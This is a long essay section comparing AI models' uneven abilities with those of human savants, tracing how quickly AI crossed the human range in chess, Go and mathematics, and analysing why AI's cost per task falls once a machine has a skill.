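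Fuller may therefore have been a very able man whom slavery denied an education, rather than a savant. The evidence of narrow interests is stronger for Buxton, but he had little education either, and Treffert himself calls diagnoses of the dead "always problematical and suspect". A gap in someone's skills is weak evidence of inability if they never had the chance to learn. The same is true of AI models, which may be bad at counting rows of letters mainly because no developer has given them practice at it.

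### Where the comparison holds and where it fails

| | Savants | Chess programs | General AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of strength | usually one, sometimes several | one | many |
| Level elsewhere | often well below average, sometimes above it | no ability | from below ordinary adults to above experts |
| Rule-based strengths | often | entirely | partly |
| Strengths combine with other skills | sometimes | no | often |
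| Passing the skill on | slow teaching, if it works at all | copying | copying |

Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, could only play chess and could not read a newspaper or even play draughts. Early AI systems were far narrower than any savant, since every savant also has a range of ordinary human abilities.

General models, by contrast, have a wider range of skills than savants. Kim Peek, who inspired the film *Rain Man*, was probably the savant whose strengths were most like a language model's. He memorised more than 6,000 books and knew 14 fields in great depth, from geography to sport. But the best models also write software, translate between dozens of languages and prove theorems. Savants with several skills aren't rare if the definition is broad. In Meilleur and colleagues' sample, 72% of the people with a talent had more than one, though the skills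 counted fell into only six areas.

Savants and AI models differ more in how well they perform outside their strengths. Suppose a savant scores 3 standard deviations above the human average on one ability and 2 below it on nine others. Suppose an AI model has the reverse profile, with nine abilities 2 above the average and one 3 below it. Google DeepMind's jaggedness index is 1.5 for both because it measures only how widely the scores spread, so it doesn't show that the savant is below average on most abilities and the model is above average on most. On written tasks, the best models are closer to the second profile, although they have several weaknesses rather than one, including counting and spatial judgment.

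AI most resembles a human savant in skills that follow rules, such as calendar calculating. A year of 365 days is 52 weeks and one day, so a given date moves forward by one weekday each year, or by two if a 29 February falls in between. The first of March was a Friday in 2013, a Saturday in 2014, a Sunday in 2015 and a Tuesday in 2016. Calendar calculators seem to grasp such patterns, though they may not be able to state them. *In Prototypical Autism, the Genetic Ability to Learn Language Is Triggered by Structured Information, Not Only by Exposure to Oral Language* describes how they can also work backwards, listing the years in which March begins on a Friday as fast as they can name a weekday. AI models are likewise at their best in mathematics and programming, where exact rules determine what is correct.

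This part of the comparison has limits for both savants and AI models. A study of 51 savants, which Treffert summarises, described their skills as rigid and uncreative, and he once thought the same. He changed his mind after watching some savants for decades. Lemke began by replaying music exactly, later improvised on it, and eventually composed his own songs. In a 1987 experiment, five musical savants with an average IQ of 59 did better on tests of musical inventiveness than six children who had studied music for two years. AI models are also good at translating and explaining things, for which nobody has written down complete rules.

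Experience kept changing Lemke's playing, whereas a model's parameters normally stay fixed after release. Savants' motives for practising also have no obvious counterpart in AI. A savant may practise for years because the subject is absorbing, but developers decide what a model is trained to do. *Savant syndrome has a distinct psychological profile in autism* (Hughes, Ward and colleagues, 2018) compared 44 autistic adults who reported savant skills with 36 who didn't. Those with savant skills reported more obsessional behaviour, greater sensory sensitivity and a stronger drive to analyse systems.

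General models can often use several strengths in one piece of work, as GPT-6 Astra did when it played unfamiliar games. Deep Blue could not, because chess was its only skill. Combining strengths fails when a task also needs something the model does badly, such as judging positions in a picture.

The most important difference for the economy is that software can be copied, which set even chess programs apart from savants. Hughes and colleagues taught the rules of calendar calculating to people with and without savant skills, so human teachers can pass on some of what a savant knows. But teaching is slow, and nobody can transfer Buxton's speed and memory. Fuller's skill was lost when he died in 1790. A company with one copy of a capable model can run thousands, limited mainly by its computers. The copies all have the same weaknesses, unlike a group of people, whose weaknesses differ.

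### Savant systems and strange intelligence

Schneider's argument depends less on the clinical comparison than the term "savant system" suggests. *The Global Brain Argument*, which Chilson and Schwitzgebel discuss at length, defines a savant system as one that exceeds people in at least one area but falls below them in others. Schneider includes chatbots such as ChatGPT. She disputes the common assumption that AI will progress from narrow systems to "strict" artificial general intelligence, which behaves like a normal person on ordinary mental tasks, and then to superintelligence, which exceeds people at nearly everything. Schneider points out that chatbots would have to get worse at some things to behave like a normal person. Anyone waiting for a humanlike AI as a sign that superintelligence is near might therefore never see one.

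The savant comparison is a good objection to the expected sequence, but the category is very broad. It includes both a chess program that can't read and a model that beats experts in most sciences but miscounts mugs, because each combines superhuman strengths with subhuman weaknesses. We therefore learn little about how much a system can do from calling it a savant.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel go further and argue against ranking minds on any single scale. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and it is more general when it works across a wider range of goals and environments. A system can be good at one kind of goal and bad at another, and the number of possible kinds is vast. To give a system a single score, someone has to list the kinds of task, measure performance on each, decide how much each counts and choose how to combine the results.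 There is no uniquely correct way to make these choices, so two equally reasonable methods can give the same system very different scores.

The ranking of two systems can depend on how their skills are weighted. For example, system A scores 90 in mathematics and 30 in visual tasks, and system B scores 60 and 70. If mathematics has a weight of *w* and visual tasks have a weight of 1 − *w*, A's total is 30 + 60*w* and B's is 70 − 10*w*. A ranks higher if *w* is above 4/7, or about 57%, and B ranks higher if it is below. The scores don't determine which weight to use. But if system C scores 95 and 80, it beats both A and B whatever the weight. We can therefore rank some minds without choosing weights, and we need to choose them only when each mind is better than the other at something.

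A single scale would have a firmer basis if one real capacity lay behind performance on all tasks. Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that even people have such a capacity. They cite the psychologist Howard Gardner, who argued that people have several separate intelligences, and they describe human intellectual skills as poorly correlated. This is the weakest step in their argument, because the positive manifold contradicts it. Savants don't refute the positive manifold, since correlations of that size leave plenty of room for exceptions. But the argument about AI doesn't need this step. Even if one capacity explained all of people's test scores, AI systems might lack it, or it might link different skills in them.

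Chilson and Schwitzgebel call typical human intelligence "familiar" and AI "strange", based on how similar a mind is to ours. Similarity comes in degrees, and a dog's intelligence is more familiar to us than an octopus's. A system can also act like us while working completely differently inside. They expect AI to remain strange because its design, origins and goals are so unlike those of any animal. One of the weaknesses they list is that AI doesn't interpret everyday scenes reliably, and this was still true of the best models in the exams of late 2026.

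A silly mistake does not disprove great ability in an AI. Researchers can alter a picture so slightly that people see no difference, yet an image-recognition program labels it wrongly. A 2019 study by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found that the programs were responding consistently to real features of the pictures that people can't see, so such errors don't prove that the programs understand nothing, as critics have claimed. People have comparable blind spots, and we don't take optical illusions as proof that people lack intelligence. Alan Turing made a similar point in 1950, writing that "we too often give wrong answers to questions ourselves" to be pleased when a machine does. A repeated mistake does show that the system can't be trusted with that kind of task, which may be all an employer needs to know.

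A high test score does not prove broad ability. Language models can score above the human average on IQ tests, but we can't infer a model's other abilities from its score the way we can with a person.

### How much of the single scale survives

One number predicts most benchmark scores, which supports using a single scale. The Epoch Capabilities Index relies on this, and a plain average of benchmark scores also predicted well in Zhu's data. A model's high score on one test is therefore some evidence of how its other abilities compare with those of other models. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's second conclusion is too strong if it denies this. But this evidence only compares models with each other, and the extension of the index that includes people uses four scales instead of one.

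Ordinary people also have uneven profiles, so AI's unevenness differs from ours in degree. IQ also depends on someone's choice of tests and weights. In people, this choice makes little difference because skills rise and fall together, so those who rank high on one broad set of tests nearly always rank high on another. The choice matters much more when comparing AI with people, because AI can be far ahead in mathematics and people far ahead in counting objects.

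A different objection is that AI looks uneven only because we measure it against ourselves. On a human scale, the average person has a smooth profile by definition. If we standardised scores on the models' averages instead, the models would look smooth, and people would look unusually good at seeing and very bad at arithmetic. Chilson and Schwitzgebel agree, adding that humans would likewise look poor at echolocation if measured against dolphins. Jaggedness is therefore relative to the scale we choose, not a defect inside the machine. The human scale is still the right one for practical purposes, because people designed jobs, exams and tools around the human mix of skills.

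The single scale may also work as a rough picture of the long-term trend. The online essay *Let's stop making "Intelligence scale" graphs with humans and AI* complained that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a current model at the time, could write code and speak dozens of languages but produced 401 words when asked for exactly 269. A reader replied that OpenAI's o3 had since managed the task. Another expected AI to go from worse than people at almost everything to better at almost everything in under five years, and thought a single scale would describe that change well enough. The author still thought it would describe the change poorly.

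Both are partly right. If AI is worse than people at everything or better at everything, any set of weights gives the same ranking, as with system C. If it is better at some skills and worse at others, the ranking depends on the weights, and the line doesn't show which skills have already passed the human level. People whose income depends on one of those skills need that information more than an overall score.

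## How quickly and how evenly AI passes through the range of human skill

People who earn their living from a skill need to know how long AI will take to get from an ordinary person's level to that of the best in the world. They also need to know whether AI is improving at many kinds of work together, because if it is, moving to different work gives little protection. These questions are separate because progress can be very fast in one field and slow in most others, or slow everywhere.

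### How wide the human range is

The human range on a task is the distance between an ordinary performer and the best people in the world. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom both pictured this range as tiny. They placed minds on a line, with a mouse and a chimpanzee on the left and, further along, a "village idiot" and Einstein almost side by side. Some people infer that AI will need little effort to get from one to the other, so its progress will look very fast once it reaches our level. The reply in AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* is that human abilities cover a substantial range compared with the space below them. AI Impacts, a group that researches how AI progresses, concedes that no good single measure exists for comparing minds of different species. (Chilson and Schwitzgebel would object to drawing the line at all.)

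Part of this disagreement is about what to measure. In 1935 the psychologist David Wechsler compared roughly the best and worst person in a thousand on abilities that have natural units, such as running speed, and found that the best were often only two or three times as good as the worst. But most people can't make any progress on a famous open problem in mathematics, so by that measure they are closer to a chimpanzee than to a leading mathematician.

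Both observations can be true, because small differences compound over a long piece of work. Suppose one person gets each step of an argument right 99% of the time and another 90%. Over 100 steps, the first has a 37% chance of making no mistakes and the second has about one chance in 38,000.

Chess has an unusually good scale for this. In the Elo rating system, a player rated *d* points above an opponent can expect to score

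1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

points per game, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), beginners are at about 800, average players at 1500, and the highest rating any person has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2882. By the formula, an average player could expect about one point from 2,850 games against Carlsen at his peak. The best program of July 2020 had a rating of 3558, and Carlsen could expect about 2% of the points against it. The distance from beginner to champion was therefore about three times the distance from the champion to the best program of 2020. In chess, at least, the human range is wide.

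### How long AI took to cross it

AI Impacts also estimated how long AI took to get from beginner level to top human level at several tasks. The chess estimate starts in 1957, with a program rated at about 800, and ends in 2006, when the program Rybka was rated higher than any person. It doesn't end in 1997, when Deep Blue beat the world champion, because winning one match doesn't show that a player is stronger overall. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) ends the Go estimate in 2017. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player that May, and by October a newer version had beaten the May version in 89 of 100 games.

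The other estimates cover English draughts (AI Impacts, *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts*), the fast strategy video game StarCraft (Korzekwa, 2020, *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*), and ImageNet, a test of naming what is in a photograph (AI Impacts, 2020, *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet*).

| Task | Beginner level | Top human level | Years |
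|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | about 49 |
| English draughts | between 1956 and 1961 | 1994 | 33 to 38 |
| Go | before 1987 | 2017 | more than 30 |
| StarCraft | 1998 | 2018 | about 21 |
| ImageNet | 2012 | 2015 | 3 |

Many of these dates are rough. The chess rating for 1957 comes from an unsourced chart, and the early Go levels are informed guesses. The StarCraft figure does not extend to the level of the world's best player, because the professional whom DeepMind's program beat in 2018 seems to have finished 13th in that year's championship circuit.

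AI crossed the human range fastest on ImageNet, which also has the weakest human baseline. AI Impacts based the beginner level on five people, the researchers themselves and a few friends, who got between 74% and 89% of the pictures right with five guesses at each. The top level was the 5.1% error rate of the better of two people who had studied the categories and practised. Nobody competes at labelling photographs, so we don't know how good a person could become after years of practice. If the top level had come from someone with that much practice, AI would probably have taken longer to cross the range.

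How long AI takes to cross the human range depends on how fast it is improving as well as on how wide the range is, so these figures can't settle the dispute about width. Chess programs gained about 43 Elo points a year between 1957 and 2006, and about 47 a year from then until 2020. The pace hardly changed when they passed the best people, so reaching the human level seems to have neither slowed nor sped up progress. Chess took half a century because the range was wide and 43 points a year was slow. The table is therefore a poor guide to how long a crossing will take today, when developers have far more computing power and money.

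### Mathematics

AI has moved much faster in mathematics, taking about five years to go from schoolwork to proofs that no person had managed. Five years before the results of October 2026, AI systems still struggled with simple word problems from primary school, as Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) recall in *On mass-produced math*. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, matching the best school students in the world. Sixteen months later, Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis.

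Most of the famous results came in the second half of 2026. In mid-May, OpenAI announced that a model had disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can be the same distance apart (The Washington Post, 2026). On 1 August, the company published ten more results on long-standing problems. OpenAI estimated that finding all ten solutions would cost about $2,000 at an existing model's prices, according to The Algorithmic Bridge.

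On 6 October OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. One proved part of the Riemann hypothesis, which is that all the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function have real part ½. These zeros lie in a vertical strip with real parts between 0 and 1. Before October, mathematicians could exclude them only from thin slivers at the strip's edges, which narrow with distance from the real axis. The paper excluded all zeros with real parts above 7/8 and, by symmetry, below 1/8, which together make up a quarter of the strip. The full proof came about six weeks later.

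*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) gives the best measure of the overall pace. It ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most discussed, 32 were resolved in the six months to early December 2026, more than in the 34 years from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a single year was four. The pace rose at least 70-fold, from less than one a year (at most 31 in 34 years) to a rate of 64 a year. Finding a counterexample can be easier than proving that something always holds, but among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up only a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of people's over the previous decade. The faster pace therefore can't be explained by AI being good only at finding counterexamples.

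A 70-fold rise in solved problems can overstate how much the models improved at mathematics, because a problem counts only when it is solved completely. A mathematician or model slightly too weak for every problem on the list scores zero, and a modest improvement can then bring many of them within reach at once. A company can also run copies of the same model on thousands of problems in the same week, which makes the jump bigger. The pace could slow again once the problems that suit AI best are solved.

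Even within mathematics, progress was uneven. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI's model tried about 4,000 problems and produced results for 372 of them, or 9%. It completely solved 63% of those, or about 6% of everything it tried. Some of its successes came from connecting distant fields. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes finding a favourite trick of his in the model's solutions to two very different problems. The trick replaces one kind of geometric object with another from a different branch of mathematics.

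Mathematicians had little warning of AI's progress in their field. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), 111 of Erdős's problems moved from "open" to "solved" on a website that tracks them between the start of 2024 and August 2025. But some of those solutions were rediscoveries of old ones, and many problems on the site were obscure. In early 2026 the mathematician Daniel Litt told Epoch AI that virtually every leading model had won gold at the last olympiad, but he thought AI's mathematical abilities could stay jagged for a long time. By October there was a partial proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which another mathematician, Tim Santens, said he had thought was "complete science fiction".

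In hindsight, the olympiad medal was a warning of how soon AI would reach the top level in mathematics. In other fields with exact problems and checkable answers, such as theoretical computer science, AI may also reach the top level only a year or two after it matches talented students. This progress is much weaker evidence about work in which someone first has to decide what the problem is, because the 4,000 problems were already stated. The economic effect is also uncertain. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, knew of no direct practical use for any of October's results, but expected some uses to follow once people understood the new ideas.

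### Thousands of workplace tasks

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways AI could be progressing across ordinary work. In a "crashing wave", AI goes quickly from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding at a narrow group of tasks, then does the same with the next group. In a "rising tide", it gets gradually better at almost everything.

The study took its tasks from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of what workers in each occupation do. GPT-4 picked out the 63% of tasks on which a language model could save at least 10% of the time. GPT-5 then wrote short, realistic examples of those tasks, each containing all the information needed. The July 2026 version of the study covers 6,648 tasks and 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025. Workers with at least six months' experience in the occupation rated the models'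 answers from 1 to 9, without knowing that AI had written them. A 7 meant that a manager would accept the answer without edits, though it was only minimally sufficient. An 8 meant that the answer was as good as an average worker's, and a 9 meant that it was better.

Across more than 60,000 ratings, 60% of the answers were at least minimally sufficient, 49.7% were at least as good as an average worker's, and 27% were superior. Mertens and colleagues then related success to how long the task would take a person:

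probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−(α + β log₁₀ *T*)))

*T* is the time in minutes, and β is the slope, which measures how much harder longer tasks are for the models. For minimally sufficient answers, α was 1.02 and β was −0.27. The formula gives a success rate of 68% for a ten-minute task, 62% for 100 minutes and 55% for 1,000 minutes, which is about two working days. If the success rate is 60%, making the task ten times as long lowers it by only 6.6 percentage points.

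Newer models were better at both short and long tasks. The slope of success against task length was −0.27 for the leading models of 2023 and 2024 and −0.28 for those of 2025, so the curve moved up almost in parallel. For tasks of about an hour and a half, the leading models' success rate rose from 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to just over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. Larger models, by contrast, beat smaller ones mainly on short tasks.

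### Steep and flat curves

The research group METR had found a much steeper curve. METR's Thomas Kwa and colleagues timed skilled people on research and software tasks that took from seconds to several hours, then gave the same tasks to AI models. Their best-known measure, the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time, is called the time horizon, and it had doubled about every seven months. When Mertens and colleagues reanalysed METR's data, they got a slope of −1.08, four times as steep as their own. With that slope, making a task ten times longer lowers the success rate from 60% to 34%, compared with 53% with their own slope.

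The slope affects how much warning workers get. Suppose that the length of task models can do at a given success rate grows by *g* factors of ten a year. The log-odds of success on any one task, meaning the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, then rise by |β| × *g* a year. Going from 10% success to 90% takes a rise of about 4.4, so

years from 10% to 90% = 4.4 / (|β| × *g*)

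Mertens and colleagues found that the length of task AI can complete at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, which makes *g* about 1.34. With their slope, AI's success rate on a task would take about 12 years to rise from 10% to 90%. With METR's steeper slope and the same doubling time, it would take about three years. A worker whose tasks follow METR's slope could reasonably ignore AI one year and face serious competition from it soon afterwards.

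But the warning can be long even when the curve is steep. With METR's slope and doubling time of seven months, it is about eight years. A fast doubling time also doesn't mean that AI is improving quickly at any particular task. When the curve is nearly flat, doubling the length of a task lowers the success rate by only about two percentage points, so a model needs to improve by only two points to double its task length. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to measure progress by the success rate itself, which rose by 8 to 10 percentage points a year.

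METR's shortest tasks explain little of the large difference between the two slopes, since removing them barely changed METR's slope, which became −0.99. Errors in the workers' estimates of how long tasks take would flatten the curve, but the typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole difference. Mertens and colleagues think the kind of task matters more. METR's tasks mostly have definite right answers, such as finding a subtle bug, while many workplace tasks can have several acceptable answers.

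Computer and mathematical jobs had a slope of −0.29 in the survey, close to the average, so software work isn't steep simply because it is software work. The slope seems to depend on whether one mistake ruins the result. A program with one wrong line may fail its test, while a manager may accept a report with one weak paragraph. So we should expect AI to arrive more suddenly in work where a single error ruins the result and is easy to detect, and more gradually where people tolerate imperfect results.

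### What the ratings can and can't measure

The survey's design may also partly explain the flat curve. The models had to answer in no more than 700 words, yet the average task would have taken a person more than ten hours. A rater can find a 700-word answer to a two-day engineering problem sensible without discovering that the design would fail. If raters miss more mistakes in longer tasks, the models' success rate on those tasks will look too high and the curve too flat. Mertens and colleagues point out that the word limit could also have had the opposite effect, by making the answers to long tasks worse, but most answers were well below the limit.

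The survey also left out much of what makes work difficult. Each model gave a single written answer to a self-contained request, so it didn't have to find missing information, use a company's software or respond to a client who changed their mind. The 60% applies only to tasks that GPT-4 had selected as suited to language models. In Murray's *How will AI automation hit*, Mertens warns against reading the success rates as the share of tasks that companies can or should automate today.

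These limits matter when comparing occupations.

| Type of work | Success rate | Average task length (hours) | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installation, maintenance and repair | 69.0% | 5.1 | 0.06 |
| Personal care and service | 65.5% | 2.9 | −0.39 |
| Office and administrative support | 63.9% | 3.2 | −0.14 |
| Management | 56.0% | 16.8 | −0.28 |
| Computer and mathematical | 55.6% | 20.2 | −0.29 |
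| Legal | 49.8% | 10.1 | 0.07 |

These results don't show that AI will replace repairers before lawyers. The 69.0% covers only tasks with a written part, such as explaining a fault to a customer, and a language model can't do the physical repair. The two positive slopes are also too uncertain to distinguish from zero, partly because legal work had only 600 ratings and repair work 920.

### The forecast for 2030 and the faster progress of 2026

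Mertens and colleagues project that if progress continued at the pace of 2024 and 2025, AI would complete most of these tasks to a minimally sufficient standard 88% to 97% of the time by 2030. For superior quality, they project 78% to 91%. They call these figures an upper bound because they expect progress to slow as computing power becomes harder to scale up.

The events of 2026 make that label doubtful. None of the 41 models came out after August 2025, so the survey included none of the models behind the year's mathematical results and predates the rapid rise in scores on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3. Both advances look much more like a crashing wave. But they came on tasks with exact rules and definite answers, where we would expect steep curves, and they don't show how much better AI has become at writing a care plan or a sales proposal.

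Repeating the survey with the models of late 2026 would be a good test of whether progress has sped up. If the old trend had continued, the leading models would now succeed at about 78% of tasks that take a person an hour and a half, so a much higher figure would mean that it has. The pace matters for planning because success on these tasks would reach 90% around the middle of 2029 on the old trend, but in the autumn of 2027 if progress had doubled in speed at the start of 2026.

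The survey's main use in predicting which skilled work AI will take on next is to show that differences between fields are an unreliable guide. The 19-percentage-point gap between legal work and repair work amounts to only about 2.3 years of progress at the measured pace. Someone who switches to another kind of written work because AI does it less well today may gain just a couple of years. The survey can't show how long people will keep the parts of their jobs that it left out, such as physical work and dealing with clients over several meetings.

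## Why a rare skill becomes cheap once a machine has it

A rare skill can become cheap soon after a machine acquires it. The price of the machine's work depends on the cost of computing, the cost of checking the result, and how much profit the developer can add, rather than on how many people can do the same work. For example, OpenAI's cost estimate for the ten mathematical results it published in August 2026 works out to about $200 each, which covers running an existing model but not developing it.

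### What sets the two prices

Employers compete for the few people who have a rare skill, which raises their pay. High pay attracts newcomers, but a surgeon or a research mathematician takes ten years or more to train, and many people would never reach the required level however long they trained. Each expert can also work only so many hours. Pay can therefore stay high for decades if demand is strong.

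A developer pays for research, data and training once, and can then run as many copies of the model as its computers allow. If development costs *F*, running the model costs *m* per task, and customers buy *N* tasks, then

average cost per task = *F*/*N* + *m*

Suppose an AI model costs $500 million to develop and 50 cents per task to run. The average cost per task is $500.50 if customers buy a million tasks, but only $1 if they buy a billion. The number of people who have the skill doesn't enter this calculation. A general model also spreads its development cost over many skills, so one more skill may add little to the total.

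A skill's rarity among people can still affect what a developer charges for it. If an expert charges $300 for a task and only one developer has a model that can do it, that developer can charge $250 and still attract customers, even if running the model costs $1. A second developer with an equally good model could then charge $200, and the two could undercut each other until the price was close to the cost of running the model.

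Open-weight models make prices fall faster, because any company with suitable computers can offer them without having paid to develop them. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) expect such models to sell for little more than the cost of the chips that run them. Developers of closed models therefore have to recover most of their investment before an open model catches up, or keep offering something better.

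### From human computers to electronic ones

Calculation is the oldest large example. "Computer" used to be a job title, and Smithsonian Magazine's *Before Computers Were Machines, They Were Women* (2026) describes the job as requiring mathematical skill and a tolerance for repetition. Governments, financial institutions, navigators and engineers all relied on these workers. In the 18th century, Mary Edwards supported her family for decades by computing astronomical tables for the British government's Nautical Almanac, according to the National Women's History Museum's *Women and Computing*. The computing department at the Langley aeronautical laboratory in Virginia had trained about 400 women by 1946, according to NASA. They read, calculated and plotted the data from wind-tunnel tests.

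For a long time machines made calculation only somewhat cheaper. *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) describes a 1909 comparison by Burroughs, a maker of adding machines, in which a clerk paid eight dollars a week took nine minutes to add long columns of figures by hand and a minute and a half with the machine. In 1946 a Japanese abacus champion won four of five contests against the US Army's most expert electric calculator operator in Japan. Before the Second World War, even the best machines were only 10 to 100 times as fast as a person with a pencil.

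Progress became much faster around 1944, as electronics replaced mechanical parts. Nordhaus estimates that computing performance has improved by a factor of between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion over manual calculation, depending on the measure. From 1850 to 2006, speed rose about 2 trillion-fold, the cost of a calculation fell 7 trillion-fold after inflation, and its cost relative to wages fell 73 trillion-fold. Calculation that took 278 hours by hand cost about $460 in 2006 money. By 2006 a computer could do the same work for about $0.00000000006. *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) extended the analysis to 2022 and found that the cost was still falling rapidly, though more slowly since the mid-2010s.

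The price of arithmetic came to depend on the price of electronics, even though a calculating prodigy like Jedediah Buxton was one in millions. But human computers still worked at Langley into the 1970s, about three decades after the price trend changed, and some human computers were among the first people to operate electronic ones. The machines eventually made their old job obsolete, as Weber (2021) describes in *Relax. Machines Already Took Our Jobs*.

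Arithmetic is an unusually favourable case because a working adding machine always gives the right answer, and nobody has to check it. AI models are less reliable, so the cost of checking their output matters much more.

### Chess on a supercomputer and on a phone

Chess went from an expensive demonstration to a free program much faster. In 1997 Deep Blue ran on a supercomputer with 30 processors and 480 purpose-built chess chips, which examined about 200 million positions a second. In 2009 Pocket Fritz 4 won a tournament in Buenos Aires running on a mobile phone. It won nine games and drew one, which corresponds to a rating of 2898, slightly above the highest rating any person has reached. Ten games are a small sample, but the phone was clearly playing at grandmaster level.

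Pocket Fritz examined fewer than 20,000 positions a second, about one ten-thousandth as many as Deep Blue, so faster chips can't explain the whole change. Programmers had also found much better ways to choose which positions to examine and to evaluate them, and these improvements can be copied for free. Today anyone can download Stockfish, a free program that runs on an ordinary phone or laptop and beats the best human players, so a world-class analysis of a position costs almost nothing even though world-class players are still very rare.

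### When a machine is cheaper than a person

Most AI models sometimes fail, so a fair comparison with a person has to include the failed attempts. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, divide the cost of one attempt by the chance that it succeeds. If a model succeeds half the time, it needs two attempts on average, so a correct answer costs twice as much as an attempt. Their formula leaves out the cost of finding out whether an answer is correct. With *c* for the cost of an attempt, *v* for the cost of checking it and *p* for the success rate,

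expected cost per accepted result = (*c* + *v*) / *p*

Suppose an attempt costs $2, a check costs $30 and the model succeeds 60% of the time. An accepted result then costs $32/0.6, or about $53. The table compares this with two tasks that people do at different rates of pay.

| | Expert task | Simple task |
|---|---|---|
| Person's time and pay | 3 hours at $100 an hour | 20 minutes at $25 an hour |
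| Person's cost | $300 | $8.33 |
| Machine's cost with checking | $53.33 | $53.33 |
| Machine's cost without checking | $3.33 | $3.33 |
| Checking cost at which the two are equal | $178 | $3 |

The employer would save almost $250 by automating the expert task but would lose $45 by automating the simple one. Even if the model never failed, automating the simple task would cost $32. Skilled work can be worth automating before simple work because the same check costs a small part of an expert's fee but several times what the simple task pays.

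The example assumes that both tasks cost the same to check, which they often don't. If a worker on $25 an hour could check the simple task in five minutes, the machine's cost would fall to about $6.80, slightly less than the worker's. If the expert task needed two hours of an expert's time to check, the machine's cost would rise to about $337, more than doing the work by hand. How long a check takes relative to the work matters more than how difficult the work is. The best candidates for automation are slow, well-paid tasks with quick checks, such as finding a proof that a computer can verify.

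Erol and colleagues' figures for models from 2024 and early 2025 show that the strongest model isn't always the most economical for a task. They calculated the cost of each problem using either the model or a qualified expert, whichever was cheaper. Problems from the AIME mathematics competition cost $15.33 on average with the small open-weight model Llama-3.1-8B and $2.03 with OpenAI's o3-mini, which was trained to reason. But adding two-digit numbers cost about a two-hundredth of a cent with the small model and 400 times as much with the reasoning model o1.

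### Repeated failures and missed mistakes

The formula assumes that attempts are independent, so that a model that has just failed is as likely as before to succeed next time. Real models fail some tasks every time, and an employer who kept retrying those would pay forever. A more cautious approach is to let the model try once and have a person do the work if the check fails. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) uses a cost formula of this kind. If the check catches every mistake and the person's cost is *H*, the expected cost is

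*c* + *v* + (1 − *p*)*H*

That comes to $152 for the expert task and about $35 for the simple one. The savings on the expert task are smaller than with repeated attempts, but the decision doesn't change for either task. It never does, because both formulas give a lower cost than the person's exactly when *c* + *v* is less than *pH*. An employer can therefore decide whether a first attempt is worth making without knowing whether attempts are independent, but needs to know this to decide whether a second is.

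Unreliable checking is more dangerous, because it makes the machine look cheaper. Suppose the checker accepts every correct result but also one in ten wrong ones. Now 64% of attempts pass instead of 60%, and the cost per accepted result falls from $53 to $50. But one accepted result in 16 is wrong. If each undetected mistake costs the employer $10,000, mistakes add an average of $625 to the cost of each accepted result, bringing it to $675, compared with $300 for the expert. People also make mistakes, but Erol and colleagues assume that qualified experts are nearly always right, which favours the expert.

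### How fast AI performance is getting cheaper

The price of a fixed level of AI performance is falling 13-fold a year, according to *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026). The paper tracks the lowest price of reaching given scores on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill. In January 2025, OpenAI released a reasoning model that scored 75% on a test of graduate-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for four hundredths of a cent a question, a 725-fold fall.

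The price of a given level of AI performance falls fastest when that level is new. Roodman and Bye found that it initially falls 75-fold a year, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that the first company to reach a level can briefly charge a premium, until competitors and better technology drive the price down. The rate also varies by skill. Prices fell 16- to 19-fold a year for mathematics and 7- to 10-fold a year for puzzles based on games.

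Gundlach and colleagues found a slower fall in prices, of 5-fold to 10-fold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. Prices fell much faster at the highest scores than at the lowest, by 31-fold a year compared with 1.7-fold on the science test. To find the causes, they compared closed models with open-weight ones, whose prices should contain little profit, and then allowed for cheaper chips. After both adjustments, prices still fell about 3-fold a year, which they attribute to better algorithms. Better algorithms therefore contributed more than either cheaper hardware or competition, as they seem to have done in chess.

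A price can fall without the underlying cost falling. Nils Lehr, a reader of Roodman and Bye's article, pointed out that investors have let AI companies run at a loss, so part of the fall in prices may be a subsidy to customers. The open-weight data suggest that subsidies aren't the whole explanation, since a company that hosts someone else's model has less reason to sell at a loss. But if investors became less willing to fund losses, prices for the leading models could fall more slowly or rise for a while.

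### How soon other developers catch up

How long a developer can charge a premium depends on how soon someone else matches its model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this delay for open-weight models by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model appears. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

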